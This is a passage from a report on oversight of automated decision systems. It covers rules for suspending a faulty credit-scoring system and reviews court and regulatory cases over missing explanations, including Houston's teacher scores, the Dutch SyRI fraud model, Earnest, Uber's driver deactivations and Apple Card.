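Naming one person matters because responsibility is often spread widely. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their overall approach to it, but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. An undated article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It recommends that deployers be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and who they escalate problems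 to.

The manager needs the authority to stop the system, and rules agreed in advance about when to do so. The main question is whether the fault is still affecting new decisions:

| What the test found | What the manager should do |
|---|---|
| One record is missing, and the cause is known and repaired | Keep the system running and check similar files |
| The system is still not saving records that the lender needs | Stop automatic refusals immediately |
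| The rebuilt score differs and nobody knows why | Set a short deadline, such as five working days, then stop automatic refusals |
| Letters are giving false reasons | Stop automatic refusals, correct the letters and search for others |
| Old records are lost, but the fault has ended | Keep the system running and offer the affected people a new assessment |

Stopping the system would not help people whose records are already gone. A new assessment at least gives them a decision the lender can explain, although it cannot show whether the old decision was right.

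The lender also needs another way to decide while the system is off, or managers will hesitate to stop it. It could return to its table of points or have loan officers take over, and should practise the switch beforehand. If switching causes delays, they will harm applicants as well as the lender, which is a reason to stop only the refusals that depend on the fault.

A time limit prevents the manager from leaving the problem unresolved. If she has neither repaired the fault nor stopped the system by the deadline, the testers should take the matter to a senior executive who can stop the system. The file should reopen only when a fresh random sample passes, because rerunning the failed cases would show only that somebody had repaired those cases.

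The AI Act will sometimes remove this discretion. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A missing log alone probably wouldn't trigger these duties. But if the reconstruction showed that a recruitment system was rejecting people because of their ethnicity, the employer would have to stop using it, even if the employer's own rules allowed five more days.

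## What courts and regulators have done when explanations were missing

An organisation that tests its own explanations can fix a fault before anyone complains. In the six cases below, outsiders raised the problem first. Three cases were mainly about a missing explanation. In two others, the authorities were mainly concerned with something else, and in the sixth, the regulator found no breach of the law it was enforcing.

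| Case | Result | Part played by the missing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers, US, 2017 | A judge let one claim go to trial, and the school district settled | Decisive |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | A court ruled that the legislation was not binding | The main reason, alongside weak privacy safeguards |
| Credit agency, Austria, 2025 | A court gave the agency four weeks to explain | Decisive |
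| Earnest, Massachusetts, 2025 | $2.5 million settlement, with no court ruling on the allegations | Accompanied alleged discrimination |
| Uber, Netherlands, 2026 | €825 million fine, under appeal | Accompanied a lack of human involvement |
| Apple Card, New York, 2021 | No finding of unlawful discrimination and no fine | Criticised but not treated as a breach |

### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

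Houston's school district rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results had improved. A private company, SAS, calculated scores for this improvement with software called EVAAS, and the district used them when deciding which teachers to keep. SAS kept its calculations secret from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had.

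The teachers' union sued. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job to which someone has a legal claim. In May 2017 a federal judge let the union's claim about fair procedure go to trial, reasoning that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He dismissed the union's other claims, including the claim that using such scores was irrational. He found that the union could win at trial, but did not rule that the district had broken the law.

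Even a known error was hard to correct. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone and would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. As a simplified example, suppose a school compares each of three teachers' pupil gains with the average for all three. The gains are 4, 6 and 8 points, so the second teacher is exactly average. If the 4 was a typing error for 10, correcting it raises the average from 6 to 8 and puts the second teacher 2 points below average.

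The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The district could not explain the scores because only its supplier knew how they worked. Its admissions also point to a governance failure, since it had no process for finding a wrong score and would not correct one by itself.

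The Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation, so a clear letter to each of them would not have been enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU put more weight on understanding, and thought a complex formula would not give the person an intelligible explanation. The Houston judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but thought the remedy was for the district to stop basing dismissals on secret scores. This meant that the employer, which had chosen the product, bore the consequences of the secrecy.

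### A secret fraud model and a late answer

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined public bodies' records on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts. A risk model flagged people who might be committing fraud so that officials could investigate them. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise adapt. It also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them.

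Campaign groups, two writers and a trade union federation challenged the legislation behind SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. They also criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent check before each project. The government did not appeal.

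The government had used SyRI in poorer districts, and without seeing the model the judges could not rule out that it produced biased results. However, they did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and they left open whether a SyRI flag counted as an automated decision under the GDPR.

The Dutch government withheld details of its fraud model, SyRI, from the public and didn't give the judges enough evidence to verify its description of the system, so it could not show that the safeguards worked. It could presumably have explained why the system flagged people, but withholding the explanation left them no better off than if nobody could explain the model. A government may have good reason to hide a fraud model from the public, as a bank may with its fraud detector, but disclosure to an independent body might have solved the problem without a new model. This was a failure of governance, because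 the legislation itself provided no adequate check.

The Austrian case began with one complaint about a credit agency in December 2018, after the agency had sent a three-page reply in November, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling and ordered the agency to supply compliant information within four weeks, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

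The agency's inadequate explanation was a breach, whether or not its score was wrong or discriminatory. The agency had replied to the complainant, but without giving a usable account of how it had reached the score. On the known facts, this was a single compliance gap. It would have been a governance failure if the agency had sent similar replies to everyone who asked and never reviewed them, but one complaint cannot establish that.

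The order came in 2025, almost six and a half years after the complaint, so an explanation would do little for someone who had needed credit in 2018. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because the CJEU had clarified the law only three months before the order.

### Earnest's refusal letters

In July 2025, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the loan default rate at each applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, had not tested its models for discrimination, and had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

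The attorney general was mainly concerned with discrimination and relied on both fair lending and consumer protection law. But inaccurate reasons can breach Regulation B even if the lender has treated everyone fairly. If the allegation about the letters was correct, Earnest's explanations did not match its decisions.

Such letters can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of her college's loan default rate but writes that her credit history is too short. Neither she nor an official who reads the letter has any reason to ask why the lender counts her college.

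Besides addressing the letters, the settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, test the models for discrimination and report to the attorney general. These terms treat the problem as a governance failure, since correcting the letters alone would have closed the individual gaps without showing Earnest where the next one might arise.

The settlement came two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex models. Lenders therefore had little reason to assume from the withdrawal that nobody would enforce the duty to give accurate reasons.

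### How much of Uber's fine concerned explanation

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch data protection authority (AP), permanently removed some of them. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

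The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The AP took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about automated decision-making, contrary to Article 13, which lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes both breaches in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026).

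The AP imposed a single fine for both breaches, and its published summary does not divide the amount between them (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The legal maximum does not indicate a split either, because the GDPR sets the same limit for both breaches, 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, which made the maximum roughly €1.78 billion, so the fine was about 46% of the maximum.

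The lack of human involvement was probably the more serious breach. Even if Uber had sent every suspended driver a full and accurate explanation, the suspensions would still have been fully automated decisions, and the AP's first finding would stand.

If an employee had properly considered each case and Uber had told the drivers nothing, Article 22 would not have applied, nor would the specific duty to describe decisions that fall under it. Uber would still have owed the drivers some information, because general transparency duties apply to profiling even when it does not lead to a fully automated decision, as the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022) found in a survey of European cases. But much of the AP's second finding depended on the first.

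CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the AP on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) likewise attributes the penalty to the automatic deactivations and the "complete absence of human intervention" in them. It also lists a separate €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, but that fine dealt with matters such as how long Uber kept their data, so it does not show how large a fine a missing explanation would bring.

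The information that Article 13 requires is different from the reasons for a particular suspension. A company can describe its system accurately when a driver signs up but never tell him why it later suspended him. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, reports that drivers lacked enough information about the reasons to understand and challenge the decisions. The EDPB's summary, which is the safer guide to the legal finding, mentions only insufficient information about profiling and automated decision-making. Still, drivers who knew neither the reasons nor how the system worked would have had great difficulty contesting a suspension.

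Uber disputes the central facts, saying it never automated permanent deactivation and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people the software affected in total.

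If the findings are upheld on appeal, they will be strong evidence of a governance failure rather than an isolated mistake in one letter, because they show that software cut off people's income for four years without anyone reviewing its decisions. Uber did not adequately explain to the drivers what the software was looking for, though it presumably knew and its rules were not too complex to explain. The AP says that Uber has since stopped the violations.

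### Apple Card

In November 2019 a software developer complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they shared their finances. Others reported similar differences. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, used an algorithm to help set the limits, and customer service staff could not give the couple a satisfactory explanation.

New York's Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had broken fair lending law. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit records, for example if one only has a card on the other's account.

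When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as income, debt and missed payments, but customers had trouble getting these explanations. The department did not fine the bank, but criticised its customer service and lack of transparency, which it thought had damaged people's trust.

The criticism exposed a weakness in customer service, where nobody turned the bank's reasons into an answer that a customer could use. It did not establish a compliance gap. Regulation B requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses an application, but an applicant who is accepted with a disappointing limit is usually not entitled to them, because people rarely ask for a particular limit when they apply for a card. It was not clearly a governance failure either, because the bank could account for its decisions when the regulator asked.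 The bank later gave customers a way to have its decisions reviewed.

This case shows the risk of treating a missing explanation as evidence of discrimination. The couple had good reason to be suspicious but, as far as the department could tell, they were wrong. A prompt, accurate answer might have prevented much of the dispute.

### What these disputes are usually about

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It organises the legal questions around what the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. All three questions arise before anyone tests whether an explanation matches the model.

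Disputes about scope are especially hard for the affected person to win, because they often depend on what happened inside the organisation. In a 2021 Amsterdam case, drivers asked Uber for information about the algorithm behind their dismissal for suspected fraud. Uber replied that a team of employees made these decisions after receiving a signal from the algorithm. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch courts treat uncontested statements as proven. The drivers did not contest Uber's account, so the court concluded that the decisions were not fully automated and denied them the information.

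An appeal court disagreed in 2023 and held that several of Uber's processes, including deactivation for suspected fraud, were automated decisions. A regulator can settle such a question much more easily than a driver, because it can demand internal records. The FPF's survey found that authorities sometimes treat a decision as solely automated even when a person took part. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore be able to prove what the reviewer did.

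Once the right applies, the parties argue about what the explanation must contain. In a second Amsterdam ruling from 2021, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first such order under the GDPR according to EU Law Analysis. The appeal court went further in 2023, ruling that Ola had wrongly rejected drivers' requests for information (summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

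In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) is sceptical about what people gain from winning these cases. He argues that organisations produce and select their own explanations, and have an interest in choosing ones that calm people down without helping them contest anything. He concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.

That overstates the law, because a false explanation breaches the duty the CJEU set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it is more convincing as a description of practice. CK, the woman in that case, could at least see that her good score conflicted with the refusal. Most people who receive a false explanation will have no such contradiction to point to.

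The interest weighed against an explanation is usually secrecy. SAS wanted to protect its product, and the Dutch government wanted to keep fraudsters from adapting. Metikoš warns that the authorities and courts that review secrecy claims under the GDPR are already overloaded, so companies can use the procedure to delay. A deadline for the review would reduce that problem, although it would not give the authorities more staff.

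In the six cases, organisations mostly had an explanation they did not give, bought scores they did not check, or allegedly gave false reasons. In none of them was the problem a neural network that nobody could interpret. The faithfulness tests described earlier would matter most in a case like Earnest's, but they would not have helped the people flagged by SyRI, who needed somebody to disclose the rule.

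Organisations also often seem to answer individual requests poorly when no court is involved. Data protection authorities and privacy experts in 30 European countries mostly thought that people who ask about an automated decision should receive several kinds of information about its logic and consequences. In practice, organisations rarely or never supply most of it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, tries to identify serious risks in their AI products before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work from 2021 to 2025. The supervision is voluntary and separate from formal investigations. The commission's observations cover transparency, the legal basis for using data, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. Missing explanations are therefore one of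 several data protection problems that this supervision can address, and a company may correct them on the regulator's advice without a fine or a judgment.

### Why the cases are a poor measure of how often explanations fail

Six cases cannot show how common missing explanations are unless we also know what share of violations regulators catch. If three lenders face enforcement in a year for giving false reasons, regulators could have caught one in ten of 30 lenders that broke the rule, or one in a hundred of 300.

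This collection of cases is also biased towards people who had help. A union brought the Houston case, campaigners brought the SyRI case, and a human rights organisation represented the Uber drivers. The Apple Card complaint came from someone whose tweets attracted national attention. A person who receives a false but plausible letter, and has no organisation to support her, will probably never appear in any collection of cases.

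*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act both give access to an explanation only to people who already have some knowledge that the system affected them. Often they want the explanation to find out whether it did.

Organisations that explain their decisions well rarely appear in court or regulatory records. If a lender sends an accurate letter and corrects a mistyped income the same week, nobody sues and no regulator publishes a decision. Without such lenders for comparison, we cannot tell from the cases which practices prevent disputes. For example, the Houston district did not audit its scores, but other districts that also failed to audit theirs may never have been sued.

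Some of these results are firmer than others. The SyRI judgment is a court ruling, which the government chose not to appeal, while the Earnest settlement left the attorney general's allegations untested. The Uber fine could change, since courts often reduce or reverse large European fines after years of appeals, according to Sterling. There are no rulings yet on Article 86 of the AI Act, so nobody knows how courts will treat an employer that explains an AI ranking badly but leaves the final decision to a recruiter.
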